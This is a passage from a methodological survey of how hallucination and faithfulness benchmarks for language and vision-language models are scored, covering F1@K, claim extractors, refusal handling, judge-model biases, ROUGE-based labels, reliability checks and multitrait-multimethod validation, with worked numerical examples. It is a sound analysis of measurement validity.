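The short answer has higher precision, but the long one has a much higher F1@20, despite its six unsupported claims. The short answer scores higher on F1@K only if K is 3 or less. Choosing K therefore means deciding how much an answer should contain, and teams choose it differently. Song and colleagues use the median number of claims across all the tested models' answers, which ranges from 11 for everyday chatbot conversations to 32 for a set of fact-seeking prompts. Adding several wordy models to a comparison can therefore lower a terse model's score. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of supported claims instead, and *FactAlign* (2024) sets K to 100.

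The same reversal occurs with real models. *HalluLens* (2025) reports long-form results in which Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, at 92.8 percent, but an F1@64 of only 73.5, compared with 95.0 for GPT-4 Turbo. Raising K to 178 reduced GPT-4 Turbo's score to 66.4. SAFE's procedure also adds to each prompt a request for as many details and examples as possible, as *FactAlign* notes, so models are prompted for long answers and score higher for giving them.

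Any K supported claims give full recall in this formula, so recall does not measure coverage. Min and colleagues give the example of a short biography of Mary I of England that is accurate but omits how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. A longer biography could reach K with minor facts and still omit this.

When S is no larger than K, F1@K simplifies to 2S ÷ (T + K). If S is below K, adding a claim raises the expected score whenever its chance of being supported is greater than S ÷ (T + K), which is half the current score. For the short answer, with K = 20, this threshold is 3/23, or 13 percent, so adding a claim that is probably unsupported can still raise the expected score. Once S reaches K, further claims help only if they raise precision.

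### Which claims the extractor keeps

Splitting the same text into claims differently can change its score. Song and colleagues found that SAFE's extractor produced four overlapping claims about Longwood House: that it is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best such museums, and one of the best in the world. If an extractor split one supported claim in the long answer into four supported ones, precision would rise from 0.80 to 27/33, or 0.82. Splitting an unsupported claim into four unsupported ones would lower it to 24/33, or 0.73.

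SAFE's extractor also kept "3.2 is a number", which is trivially true, and "I am 1000% better", which no search could confirm. Song and colleagues asked three people to compare claim lists from SAFE and VeriScore. The three preferred VeriScore's lists 93 percent of the time because they contained fewer such claims. But since VeriScore ignores opinions, advice and fiction, a model can add any amount of them without changing its score.

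Some claims lose their meaning when a program splits them. In an example from Song and colleagues, a karate victory "solidified" Chuck Norris's reputation as a martial artist. Evidence for the victory and for the reputation doesn't show that the victory solidified the reputation. VeriScore keeps such claims whole, so its claims from explanatory answers average 12 words, compared with seven for FActScore's claims from biographies. Longer claims are harder to confirm from search results, so a model that explains causes is at a disadvantage against one that lists dates.

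### Missing evidence and outside knowledge

Song and colleagues had annotators check 320 claims against search results. The results supported 55 percent of the claims, contradicted 2.8 percent, and were inconclusive for the remaining 42 percent. VeriScore counts both contradicted and inconclusive claims as unsupported, so about 94 percent of the unsupported claims in this sample were inconclusive. One was that Japanese people encountered stuffed tigers before the Meiji era, and the team found no evidence for or against it even after an extensive search.

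This rule is right for faithfulness if the evidence is the document that the model received, because unsupported content is by definition unfaithful. For factuality, a claim that lacks evidence may still be true. Min and colleagues examined 30 facts that annotators had marked as unsupported in biographies from PerplexityAI, a search-based system. For 23 percent, annotators had to read a whole Wikipedia page to find the error, often because the page did not mention something it should have mentioned if true. Annotators had wrongly marked another 10 percent, typically because the fact was missing from the person's own page. An accurate biography of someone with a thin Wikipedia page may therefore score badly.

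A verifier can also make the opposite error by relying on what it learned in training. When ChatGPT checked InstructGPT's biographies without any retrieved passages, it estimated their FActScore at 82.1 percent, compared with 42.5 percent from human annotators. With retrieved passages, its estimate fell to 47.6 percent.

Some prompts even tell the judge to use outside knowledge. The hallucination prompt in *HumaniBench* (2025) asks for a comparison with the given source "or known facts". *HalluScan* (2026) defines a faithfulness score as the share of claims that the context supports, but its prompt tells the judge to use both the context and general knowledge. The statement that the Nile crosses Egypt would probably pass under either prompt, even if the source didn't mention it. It should fail under the stricter prompt in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM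 Judges* (2026), which accepts only facts that the input context directly supports. All three papers call what they measure hallucination.

### Whether irrelevant claims count

FActScore's human annotators could mark a fact as irrelevant to the person in the biography. The published scores include these facts in the total, so each one lowers precision as much as an unsupported fact. Without them, InstructGPT's score would rise from 42.5 to about 49 percent, and PerplexityAI's from 71.5 to about 85 percent. Much of PerplexityAI's shortfall comes from irrelevant facts, because it often copied search results that had little to do with the person.

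This is a flaw only if the construct excludes relevance, and Huang and colleagues' broader definition of faithfulness does not exclude it. The automatic version of FActScore complicates this, because its verifier answers only "true" or "false", so a true but irrelevant fact can count as supported. SAFE tries to remove irrelevant claims before scoring, but Song and colleagues found that this step also removes some verifiable claims.

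### Refusals and empty answers

If a model replies "I don't know", it makes no claims, so precision is 0 ÷ 0. Every metric needs a rule for this case, and the rules differ widely.

| Metric | Score for "I don't know" |
|---|---|
| FActScore | None: the average leaves the response out |
| VeriScore | 0, the same as for a response with only unsupported claims |
| MMHal-Bench | 3 out of 6, if the judge follows the scale |
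| Right-or-wrong grading | 0, the same as for a wrong answer |

FActScore leaves refusals out of its average, which favours models that refuse difficult questions. ChatGPT declined to write 14.2 percent of the biographies and scored 58.3, while InstructGPT declined 0.5 percent and scored 42.5. Counting refusals as zero would lower the scores to 50.0 and 42.3, cutting ChatGPT's lead from about 16 points to about 8. Min and colleagues recommend reporting the refusal rate and the average number of facts alongside the score.

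Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that right-or-wrong grading, by contrast, rewards guessing. A correct answer scores 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. A model with probability p of being right gets p points on average by guessing and none by saying "I don't know", so guessing is better whenever p is above zero, even for a stranger's birthday, where p may be 1/365. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but possibly less than for a fair answer containing a hallucination.

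Their remedy is to state a confidence target t in the question and subtract t ÷ (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for guessing is then:

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

The expected score for answering is positive only if the model's probability of being right, p, is greater than the confidence target, t. With a target of 75 percent, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so a model that is 60 percent sure would lose 0.6 points on average by guessing and should refuse. Kalai and colleagues want mainstream benchmarks to use this rule, because a separate hallucination test will have little influence if most other tests still reward guesses.

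The argument applies to faithfulness when a question has no answer in the supplied document. A faithful model would say so and get 0, while a model that guesses from memory may score a point. The argument does not apply to every metric, because a model scored on precision can leave out a doubtful claim without losing points, and one scored by MMHal-Bench may gain by refusing. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that dividing responses into right, wrong and "I don't know" ignores how serious an error is and the many ways to express doubt. Language models grade some of these benchmarks and may occasionally mark a confident wrong answer as correct, which would weaken the penalty for errors.

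### What judges prefer

Judges also respond to features unrelated to support. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) lists several known biases:

- Verbosity bias favours longer answers regardless of quality.
- Position bias favours whichever answer comes first, or whichever comes last.
- Self-enhancement bias favours the judge's own writing.
- Authority bias favours answers with citations, even invented ones.

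Stronger judge models are still biased. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and other capable judges remained highly susceptible to several of the 12 biases tested. For *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), researchers added cues about an answer's source, date or social setting to prompts that asked a judge to compare two answers. The judges often changed their verdicts without mentioning the cue. The effect was moderate for factual explanations and larger for creative writing, so results from general judging may overstate the bias in hallucination tasks.

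There is less evidence from hallucination tasks, but it is also unfavourable. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, reports that judge models detect hallucinations in clinical summaries poorly. On some measures of summary quality, they agree with experts less than BERTScore does, an older metric that compares texts by similarity of meaning. The review also warns that a GPT-based judge may miss errors in GPT-written text because both models have the same gaps in knowledge. This problem is separate from a preference for familiar prose, so telling the judge to ignore style would not fix it.

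A judge that grades a whole answer can give it a higher grade for being longer, and MMHal-Bench's prompt explicitly encourages detailed analysis. A claim checker's verifier reads one claim at a time, so length mostly affects the score through T and K. The prompt in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* tells the judge to ignore style and to prefer a short factual answer over a longer one with unsupported claims. An easy way to test whether a judge follows this instruction is to repeat or pad an answer without adding claims and see whether the grade changes.

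### Overlap scores used as ground truth

Researchers also use automatic scores to label test data for hallucination detectors, programs that use signals such as a model's uncertainty to estimate whether its answer is wrong. They often use ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that an answer and a reference answer share in the same order. They often label an answer as a hallucination if it scores below 0.3. If the reference is "Paris", the correct answer "The capital of France is Paris" shares one of its six words with the reference and scores 0.29, so it is labeled a hallucination.

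*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski et al., 2025) compared this rule with human labels on 200 answers, deliberately including cases where ROUGE and a GPT-4o-mini judge disagreed. Each method caught 95.7 percent of the answers that people considered wrong, but only 40.1 percent of the answers ROUGE flagged were wrong, compared with 73.6 percent for the judge. The sample was unusually difficult, and the study counted refusals as hallucinations.

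The detectors' measured performance depended on which labels were used. One detector uses perplexity, a measure of how low a probability the model assigned to its own answer. On one set of questions, its score for ranking wrong answers above right ones (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) fell from 0.852 with ROUGE labels to 0.584 with the judge's labels. Janiak and colleagues call this a 45.9 percent drop because they divide by the lower score. Dividing by the original score gives 31 percent. Not every detector scored lower with the judge's labels, and perplexity scored higher with them for a different model on trivia questions.

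Answer length explains much of the gap. Answers of more than 100 tokens (words or parts of words) consistently fell below the ROUGE threshold whether or not they were correct, so a detector could do well by responding to length. Scores from EigenScore, a detector that uses a model's internal states, correlated with answer length at 0.83 and 0.89 in the two models tested. Repeating the sentences in the answers four times, which added no information, raised measured detection performance on one data set from 0.852 to 0.964.

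The entailment metric SummaC did worse than ROUGE against the judge's labels, scoring about 0.78 for both models, while ROUGE scored 0.88 and 0.83. However, this test compared short answers with short references, and SummaC was designed to compare summaries with their sources.

The judge's labels may also be affected by answer length. With those labels, the average length of a model's answers still predicted errors about as well as EigenScore did (0.71 against 0.69 for one model). Wrong answers may be longer because models often elaborate on a mistake, or the judge may grade long answers more strictly. Separating these explanations would require human labels for right and wrong answers of similar length.

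## Checking that a score is repeatable and agrees with human readers

Reading a metric's code and prompts shows where it can go wrong, but not how often it does or whether the mistakes change the ranking of models. That takes data. Four checks are worth running before anyone compares one benchmark with another:

- Retest: score the same models again with new random seeds.
- Parallel forms: score them again with reworded prompts.
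- Item review: look through the test questions for wrong or unclear answers.
- Criterion validity: compare the scores with a trusted outside standard, usually human labels.

In *Evaluating the Quality of Hallucination Benchmarks for Large Vision-Language Models*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran three of these checks on six benchmarks. They tested 20 checkpoints from nine families of open models, such as LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL, and reported each result as a correlation across models, where 1 means two sets of scores line up perfectly. They also counted how many of eight types of hallucination, such as errors of counting or spatial relation, each existing benchmark covers, rather than reviewing its items.

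| Benchmark | Task | Retest | Reworded | Agreement with people | Types covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | Yes or no | 0.9996 | 0.36 | 0.96 | 1 |
| AMBER, questions | Yes or no | 0.9986 | 0.36 | 0.93 | 3 |
| HallusionBench | Yes or no | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 8 |
| AMBER, captions (CHAIR) | Captions | 0.94 | 0.53 | 0.88 | 1 |
| OpenCHAIR | Captions | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 1 |
| MMHal-Bench | Open questions | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.45 | 8 |
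| GAVIE | Open questions | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 8 |
| HQH (the team's own) | Open questions | 0.996 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 8 |

### Repeating the test

Almost every benchmark gives similar scores when retested. MMHal-Bench and GAVIE are slightly less consistent, which Yan and colleagues attribute to the GPT judge giving different grades to similar answers. High consistency rules out little besides random noise. For example, CHAIR counts the colour orange as the fruit every time it runs, so a retest cannot detect the error.

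When a judge model does the grading, rerunning a test repeats both the tested model's answering and the judge's grading. Grading one saved set of answers twice shows how much the judge varies on its own. *JudgeSense* (2026) also separates the inconsistency caused by random sampling of the judge's output, which appears when the same prompt is repeated, from the inconsistency caused by rewording the prompt. Yan and colleagues reworded only the prompts given to the tested models, so their figures don't measure the effect of rewording the judge's instructions.

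Reliability figures also depend on how much the scored texts or models differ. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 grade short science answers against ten-point checklists. A standard coefficient of internal consistency was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for error-free verdicts. In simulations with the judge's error rate held fixed, changing only how much the answers varied in quality moved the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68. This is a problem for fixed cut-offs such as the one in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026), which treats a related coefficient above 0.7 as acceptable.

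The same caution applies to POPE's retest figure of 0.9996. The models behind it had accuracies between 55 and 83 percent, so small fluctuations could hardly change their order. The 17 newer models that Neuhaus and Hein tested were all within five F1 points of each other, and a retest on widely spaced models provides little evidence about whether POPE can rank models this close together.

### Rewording the prompt

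For yes-or-no questions, Yan and colleagues made the parallel form by negating the question, which reverses the right answer. POPE's correlation then dropped to 0.36. They blame response bias, the habit of answering "yes" or "no" whatever the question. (Their table of answers seems to have the headings for POPE and AMBER's questions swapped. The 19 pairs of scores under AMBER correlate at 0.356, which is POPE's figure, and the share of true "yes" answers there is 50 percent, as it should be for POPE.)

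With the headings corrected, MiniGPT4-LLaMA-2 answered "yes" to 88 percent of POPE's original questions and 82 percent of the negated ones, though "yes" was the correct answer to only half of each set. Qwen-VL answered "yes" to 33 percent of the original questions and 2 percent of the negated ones, and its accuracy fell from 79 to 50 percent.

Response bias can't be the whole explanation. InstructBLIP-Vicuna-7B answered "yes" about half the time on both versions, yet its accuracy fell from 83 to 37 percent. A model that always gave the same answer would have scored 50 percent, so a score of 37 suggests that this model often missed the negation and answered the original question. The negated questions therefore also test whether a model can handle negation, and a milder rewording, such as "Can you see a chair in this picture?", might give a much higher correlation. The correlation of 0.36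 is good evidence that POPE scores depend on phrasing, but it gives little reason to think the ranking under the usual phrasing is wrong.

Caption benchmarks fail for another reason, which is that their scores change when the prompt is reworded. *Toward a Stable, Fair, and Comprehensive Evaluation of Object Hallucination* reports that when the request for a description was rephrased, InstructBLIP-Flan-T5-XXL's captions on AMBER shrank from an average of 105 words to 10, and its CHAIR score improved from 0.151 to 0.037. Otter's captions grew from 47 to 63 words, and its score worsened from 0.102 to 0.128. CHAIR may still be counting correctly, since a ten-word caption has less room for invented objects, but the comparison between models now depends on how each one interprets the request. The paper also reports that averaging over several prompts, a common remedy, fails when different sets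 of prompts produce descriptions of very different lengths. Anyone comparing caption scores should at least fix the prompt and report the average caption length next to each score.

### Looking for wrong answers

An item review needs people to answer the test questions without seeing the official answers. While building HQH, Yan and colleagues threw out a question asking what "the man" was doing in a photograph of two men. They also threw out one about a sticker that read "ASCAP", because the official answer was "ASAP".

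The labels on the hardest items need the closest checking. Neuhaus and Hein found that 1.6 percent of the "no" labels in POPE's random set were wrong or ambiguous, compared with 9.5 percent in the adversarial set. The adversarial questions name objects that are likely to be in the image, so they sometimes name one that is there but that the annotators missed. Current models give few false "yes" answers on POPE, and *DASH* (2025) found so much label noise among them that it calls the benchmark saturated.

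If 3 percent of items are wrong, a random sample of 100 will contain none of them about 5 percent of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A review that finds no errors in 100 items is therefore compatible with an error rate of around 3 percent, which may be larger than the gap between two models.

### Agreement with people

For the human comparison, Yan and colleagues drew 100 image-and-prompt pairs from each benchmark (MMHal-Bench has only 96) and had three evaluators decide whether each response contained a hallucination. The evaluators read the whole response, but some metrics score only part of it. In answer to a POPE question, one model correctly said that there was a backpack in the picture, but added that it was on the ground next to a truck. In the photograph, a woman is wearing the backpack and there is no truck. POPE scores only the "yes", so the answer counts as correct.

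The team says the caption metrics agree less with people because they count only invented objects, while people also notice wrong colours and actions. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why OpenCHAIR agrees with people less than CHAIR does on AMBER (0.68 against 0.88), because both metrics have this limitation.

MMHal-Bench and GAVIE agree least with human readers. In one case the judge gave 5 out of 6 to the answer "The iPod is larger than the iPhone", although the picture showed two iPods and no iPhone. Yan and colleagues conclude that grading the degree of hallucination is too hard for current language models. But they used GPT-3.5 as the judge to save money, whereas both benchmarks originally used GPT-4. The figures of 0.45 and 0.31 may be due as much to that substitution as to the benchmarks.

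In HQH, the judge decides only whether a response contains a hallucination, which seems to help, since HQH reached 0.93 with the same GPT-3.5. HQH also has the highest reported average for consistency on retesting and rewording, but this is less impressive than it looks because the team chose its items partly for that consistency. Agreement with people is a fairer test, and POPE scores slightly higher on it.

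A judge can also be consistently too lenient and still correlate highly with the true scores. In Zhu's study, the judge's totals correlated with the true totals at 0.92, but the judge credited answers with 10.4 percent of the points they had missed and rejected only 0.1 percent of the points they had made. An auditor should ask for both error rates, which show how often the judge errs and in which direction.

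### How uncertain the correlations are

Yan and colleagues say that the evaluators reviewed the responses of all models, but the published scores cover only 19 of the 20 checkpoints on the question benchmarks and 18 on the caption benchmarks, because three specialised checkpoints were tested on only one kind of benchmark. The correlations with human labels therefore use at most 18 or 19 data points.

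The usual way to put an interval around a correlation r from n models is the Fisher transformation, which gives a 95 percent interval of:

tanh(arctanh(r) ± 1.96 ÷ √(n − 3))

Suppose 20 independent models give a correlation of 0.75. Since arctanh(0.75) is 0.973 and the margin is 1.96 ÷ √17, or 0.475, the interval runs from tanh(0.498) to tanh(1.448), which is 0.46 to 0.90. The true agreement could therefore be mediocre or excellent. The same formula, applied to the figures above, gives 0.70 to 0.95 for CHAIR on AMBER and 0.32 to 0.87 for OpenCHAIR. These intervals overlap so much that the difference between the two correlations may be due to chance. For MMHal-Bench, the interval runs from about 0 to 0.75.

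Even these intervals are too narrow, because checkpoints from the same family share training data and behave similarly. After the rewording, all four InstructBLIP checkpoints shortened their AMBER captions to 10 or 11 words. Most of CHAIR's apparent unreliability comes from this family's response to the new prompt, since leaving the family out raises the parallel-forms correlation from 0.53 to 0.87.

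*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives a medical example of the same problem, in which 600 segments of brain recordings, 20 from each source, carry about as much information as 48 independent ones. It recommends treating the number of independent groups as the sample size. Counting nine model families instead of 20 models widens the interval around 0.75 to 0.17–0.94.

The Fisher formula also assumes that scores follow a normal distribution, which they often don't. In *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021) calculated 95 percent intervals from half of their systems and documents and checked whether these contained the correlation found in the other half. The Fisher intervals did so only 72 to 87 percent of the time, partly because the second correlation is itself a noisy estimate. Repeatedly resampling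 both systems and documents with replacement and recalculating the correlation worked better, at 82 to 98 percent. For a test like that of Yan and colleagues, it would make sense to resample whole families.

A validation study needs both enough models and enough labels per model, because more of one doesn't make up for a shortage of the other. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 between two annotators who scored 50 answers for faithfulness, but it warns that 50 answers cannot validate a ranking of its 122 system configurations, since most of them have no labelled answer.

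### What human labels can and cannot settle

Standard agreement coefficients fall towards zero when almost every item gets the same rating, so the spread of ratings is the first thing to check when agreement looks low. *The Coverage Illusion* (2026) reports a coefficient of only 0.01 for faithfulness, but the average rating was 4.78 out of 5. Including more answers with errors would address this problem.

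Other disagreements come from the instructions. *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) compares the official markings of hallucinated text in a contest's validation set with markings made by the paper's own team. The team's markings had an average overlap of 0.43 with the official ones, where 1 is a perfect match, while its best automatic system reached 0.57. The team suspects that it lacked the exact reference texts and followed different guidelines. A program that agrees with the official labels better than careful people do has probably learned those labels' conventions, which may not be the right ones.

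Labels can also measure the wrong construct. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) compared automatic labels with human judgments of factual correctness. One labeller flagged 52.9 percent of correct answers as hallucinations, but only 23.2 percent after researchers removed elaborations. Some of those flags would have been right if the labels had been meant to measure whether the source supported the answer.

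Annotators may agree with one another and still miss errors. A summary is usually defined as unfaithful if even one sentence is unsupported. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, had five language models label every sentence in summaries that people had labelled only as a whole. On two of the four data sets, the human labels tracked the average of the sentence labels more closely than they tracked this strict definition, and this was true for all five models. On the other two data sets, it was true for three of the five.

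An annotator then checked 78 sentences that all five models had rejected in summaries people had approved, and confirmed that 61 were unfaithful. A metric that passes a summary with one unfaithful sentence in five could therefore agree with people better than a stricter, more accurate metric. Having annotators label each sentence or claim separately should reduce the problem, though Zhang and colleagues found signs of the same averaging within sentences.

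### What a passing score allows

A metric that passes all four checks is fit to rank models similar to those tested, with the same prompts and kind of input. The models in the study by Yan and colleagues are old, and newer ones may handle negated questions better or make subtler errors. Both the good and the bad figures therefore need checking against new data before anyone relies on them.

Agreement between model averages also doesn't show that a metric can pick the better of two texts written for the same input. In one of the data sets used by Deutsch and colleagues, the word-overlap score ROUGE-1 correlated with human ratings at about 0.6 across systems but only about 0.3 across summaries of the same document. The checks don't show why a metric agrees with people either. If the models that invent the most also write the longest captions, a score based only on length would pass the comparison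 with human ratings too.

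## Testing whether benchmarks agree for the right reason

Two hallucination scores may rank models in the same order because both respond to unsupported content, because both respond to length, or because the same judge model produced them. A single correlation can't separate these explanations, however high it is. To separate them, we need to score the models on at least one other construct and compare several correlations.

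### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, worked out how to make this comparison for psychological tests. One of their examples comes from a 1934 study of schoolchildren, in which classmates rated each child's courtesy and honesty and a word-association test measured the same traits. The classmates' ratings of the two traits correlated at 0.74, but their honesty ratings correlated at only 0.12 with the test's measure of honesty. The classmates had probably rated each child on a general impression, which psychologists call a halo effect.

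Campbell and Fiske conclude that every score combines a trait with a method of measuring it, and that either can make two scores agree. They define reliability as agreement between two very similar methods, and validity as agreement between two very different ones. Their procedure, applied to faithfulness metrics, has four steps:

1. Choose at least two constructs and at least two methods that have as little in common as possible.
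2. Score the same models on every combination of construct and method.
3. Put all the correlations in one table, with the reliability of each score on the diagonal.
4. Compare the correlations in a fixed order.

The comparisons start with the correlation between two methods of measuring the same construct, which should be clearly above zero. This is the test of convergent validity. The other three comparisons test discriminant validity:

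- The same-construct correlation should be higher than correlations between scores that share neither construct nor method. Campbell and Fiske admit that this sounds too obvious to state, but they found that published tests often failed it.
- It should also be higher than correlations between different constructs measured by the same method. Most of the tests they reviewed failed here.
- The constructs should relate to each other in the same way whichever method measures them.

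The same comparisons work on gains from training as well as on scores.

Finding two independent methods takes some care. If MMHal-Bench's judge is given a wrong list of objects, it will make the same mistake as an object-list metric and appear to confirm that metric's result. A judge that is given the photograph itself is a better second method.

Asking a judge for two grades in one prompt can also make the grades agree. Campbell and Fiske describe a 1954 study that measured people's popularity and expansiveness, the tendency to like many others. When observers rated both traits in one task, the ratings correlated at 0.84 in one setting and 0.73 in another. When the two scores came from separate tasks, the correlations were 0.47 and 0.32. It therefore makes sense to have the judge grade faithfulness and coverage in separate prompts.

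Agreement between two methods is enough for a minimal claim of convergence, but the test can distinguish a score only from the other constructs in the table. Campbell and Fiske recommend including at least two constructs that should be unrelated. For captions, these might be faithfulness and grammatical correctness.

### A worked example

Suppose we score captions from 40 models for faithfulness and coverage, using two methods. The object-list method uses 1 − CHAIRi for faithfulness and AMBER's Cover for coverage. The judge sees each photograph and grades each property in a separate prompt. Higher is better on all four scores. The figures below are invented, and those in brackets are reliabilities.

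| | Faithfulness, list | Coverage, list | Faithfulness, judge | Coverage, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, list | (0.90) | | | |
| Coverage, list | −0.65 | (0.95) | | |
| Faithfulness, judge | 0.45 | −0.10 | (0.85) | |
| Coverage, judge | −0.20 | 0.50 | 0.60 | (0.90) |

The two faithfulness scores correlate at 0.45 and the two coverage scores at 0.50. With 40 independent models, the 95 percent interval around 0.45 runs from 0.16 to 0.67, so the agreement is probably not due to chance. Both correlations are well above −0.20 and −0.10, the correlations between scores that share neither construct nor method. Taken alone, these correlations suggest that both methods work.

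The first problem is that the judge's grades for faithfulness correlate more with its own grades for coverage (0.60) than with the object list's faithfulness scores (0.45). The object list's two scores are negatively correlated (−0.65), and this relation is also stronger than that of either same-construct pair. A faithfulness score that we can largely predict from coverage is a problem whether the correlation is positive or negative, even though −0.65 would pass under a strict reading of "higher". For this reason, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* compares the absolute values of correlations when it tests individual benchmarks.

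A negative correlation between faithfulness and coverage could be genuine, since models that mention more objects have more chances to get one wrong. But the true correlation can't be both negative and positive across the same 40 models, and the intervals around the two values (−0.80 to −0.42 and 0.35 to 0.77) are too far apart for chance to be a good explanation. At least one method is therefore distorting the relation.

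Campbell and Fiske estimate a method effect by comparing a same-method correlation with the matching correlations across methods. Here the cross-method values average −0.15. By this estimate, the object list lowers the correlation between faithfulness and coverage by 0.50 and the judge raises it by 0.75, so the judge is the first thing to investigate. It may give any long, well-written caption high grades for both properties. We could check this with captions whose quality we already know. For a photograph of a man, a bench, a dog and a bicycle, "A man sits on a bench" should get a top grade for faithfulness and a low one for coverage.

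### Correcting for unreliable scores

Random error lowers correlations, so a developer might blame the modest 0.45 on noisy scores. The usual correction is:

corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of one score × reliability of the other)

For the two faithfulness scores, this gives 0.45 ÷ √(0.90 × 0.85), or about 0.51. If both methods measured only faithfulness, apart from random error, the corrected value would be close to 1, so noise explains little of the disagreement. The other correlations need the same correction before we compare them. The judge's 0.60 becomes 0.69 and the object list's −0.65 becomes −0.70. Both are still stronger than 0.51, so the scores still fail the test.

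The correction can be much larger for an unreliable test. In the 1934 study, the word-association measure of honesty had a reliability of 0.38, against 0.80 for the classmates' ratings. Correcting for unreliability raises the correlation between these two measures of honesty from 0.12 to 0.22, but it also raises the correlation between the classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty from 0.74 to 0.91.

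The corrected correlation depends on which kind of reliability the formula uses. Agreement between reworded prompts was 0.53 for CHAIR on AMBER. If the 0.90 came from a retest, replacing it with 0.53 would raise the corrected correlation from 0.51 to 0.67, so a less stable metric would look more valid. Anyone reporting a corrected correlation should also give the uncorrected one and say which reliability they used.

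Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, correct for random error when they estimate the correlations in the matrix. They measure each combination of trait and method with several indicators, then use a statistical model to estimate the correlations between the underlying variables. They formally test Campbell and Fiske's comparisons, with a standard error for each difference. For caption metrics, the indicators could be scores on separate batches of photographs. However, Marsh and colleagues demonstrate their method on 18,047 people, and a comparison of hallucination metrics may have only a few dozen models.

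### How far real hallucination metrics agree

*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared six sets of metrics on four dialogue and question-answering data sets, using 37 language models from five families. Its comparison with human labels used responses that came with two of the data sets, Begin and HaluEval. Older models such as GPT-2 and ChatGPT wrote those responses, so the comparison provides little evidence about how accurate the metrics are on responses from the 37 models.

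The table gives each metric's F1, weighted by class size, for separating hallucinated responses from the rest. Random labels would score between 0.50 and 0.56.

| Metric | Begin CMU | Begin TC | Begin WoW | HaluEval dialogue | HaluEval questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT judge | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Ensemble | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Critic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
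| K-BertScore | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Q² | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| Consistency | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.54 |

The judge is the only metric that stays well above chance on every set. The paper calls it GPT-4, but it was the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Critic is a classifier trained on dialogue. It does well on Begin, which is also dialogue, but poorly on both parts of HaluEval. Q² generates questions about a response and checks whether the source gives the same answers. It does best on question answering. K-BertScore measures similarity in meaning between the response and the source, and Consistency is a trained evaluator of factual agreement. The ensemble combines the other five.

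Some of the higher figures mean very little because the metrics flagged almost every response. On Begin CMU, Consistency labelled 2,949 of 2,950 responses as hallucinations. People had labelled about 83 percent of them that way, so Consistency was right 83 percent of the time, the same as the GPT judge. On Begin TC it again flagged all but one response and got a higher F1 than the judge (0.74 against 0.71). K-BertScore also flagged almost everything in both sets. The two metrics therefore gave the same correct labels more than 80 percent of the time. Kulkarni and colleagues call this a false "mirage" of success.

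Rank correlations, which are less easily inflated when metrics all flag everything, were mostly weak. Consistency had a moderate negative correlation with the GPT judge on Begin. K-BertScore and Q² had a mild positive correlation on all the data sets, but the metrics in general agreed substantially only on Begin WoW.

Campbell and Fiske write that when two methods fail to agree, both may be poor, one may measure something else, or the trait may not be a single thing. The human labels suggest that Consistency, at least, is a poor measure of hallucination on these data. In other cases the metrics have different definitions. Kulkarni and colleagues found that Gemma models often declined to answer, which lowered their K-BertScore but raised their scores from Critic and the judge. On the FaithDial data set, the judge's prompt also counts a response as hallucinated if it adds anything to an expert's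 reply, even if the source supports the addition.

This study has no scores for coverage or any other separate construct, so it can show that metrics disagree but not why the better ones agree. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest combining metrics, and their ensemble comes close to the judge on average. But factor analysis, the technique behind the ensemble, extracts whatever the metrics have in common, which may be a shared bias. The ensemble also flagged all but one response on Begin CMU, and its F1 on HaluEval dialogue was 0.45, compared with 0.74 for the judge alone.

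### Benchmarks that share a judge

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* looks for method effects in a much wider range of tests. The researchers ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks under 11 concepts, such as reasoning, bias and refusal of harmful requests. They then dropped four benchmarks that barely separated the models and four that seemed to reward following the answer format more than ability, which left 48.

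To test the effect of scoring methods, the team calculated how closely each pair of benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal agreed in ranking the models. A regression predicted these correlations from whether the two benchmarks shared a concept and whether they shared a scoring format. When the formats were multiple choice, exact match and judge model, the coefficient was 0.275 for a shared format and 0.138 for a shared concept. When the formats were reduced to judge and no judge, the coefficients were 0.526 and −0.058, so only a shared format predicted similar rankings.

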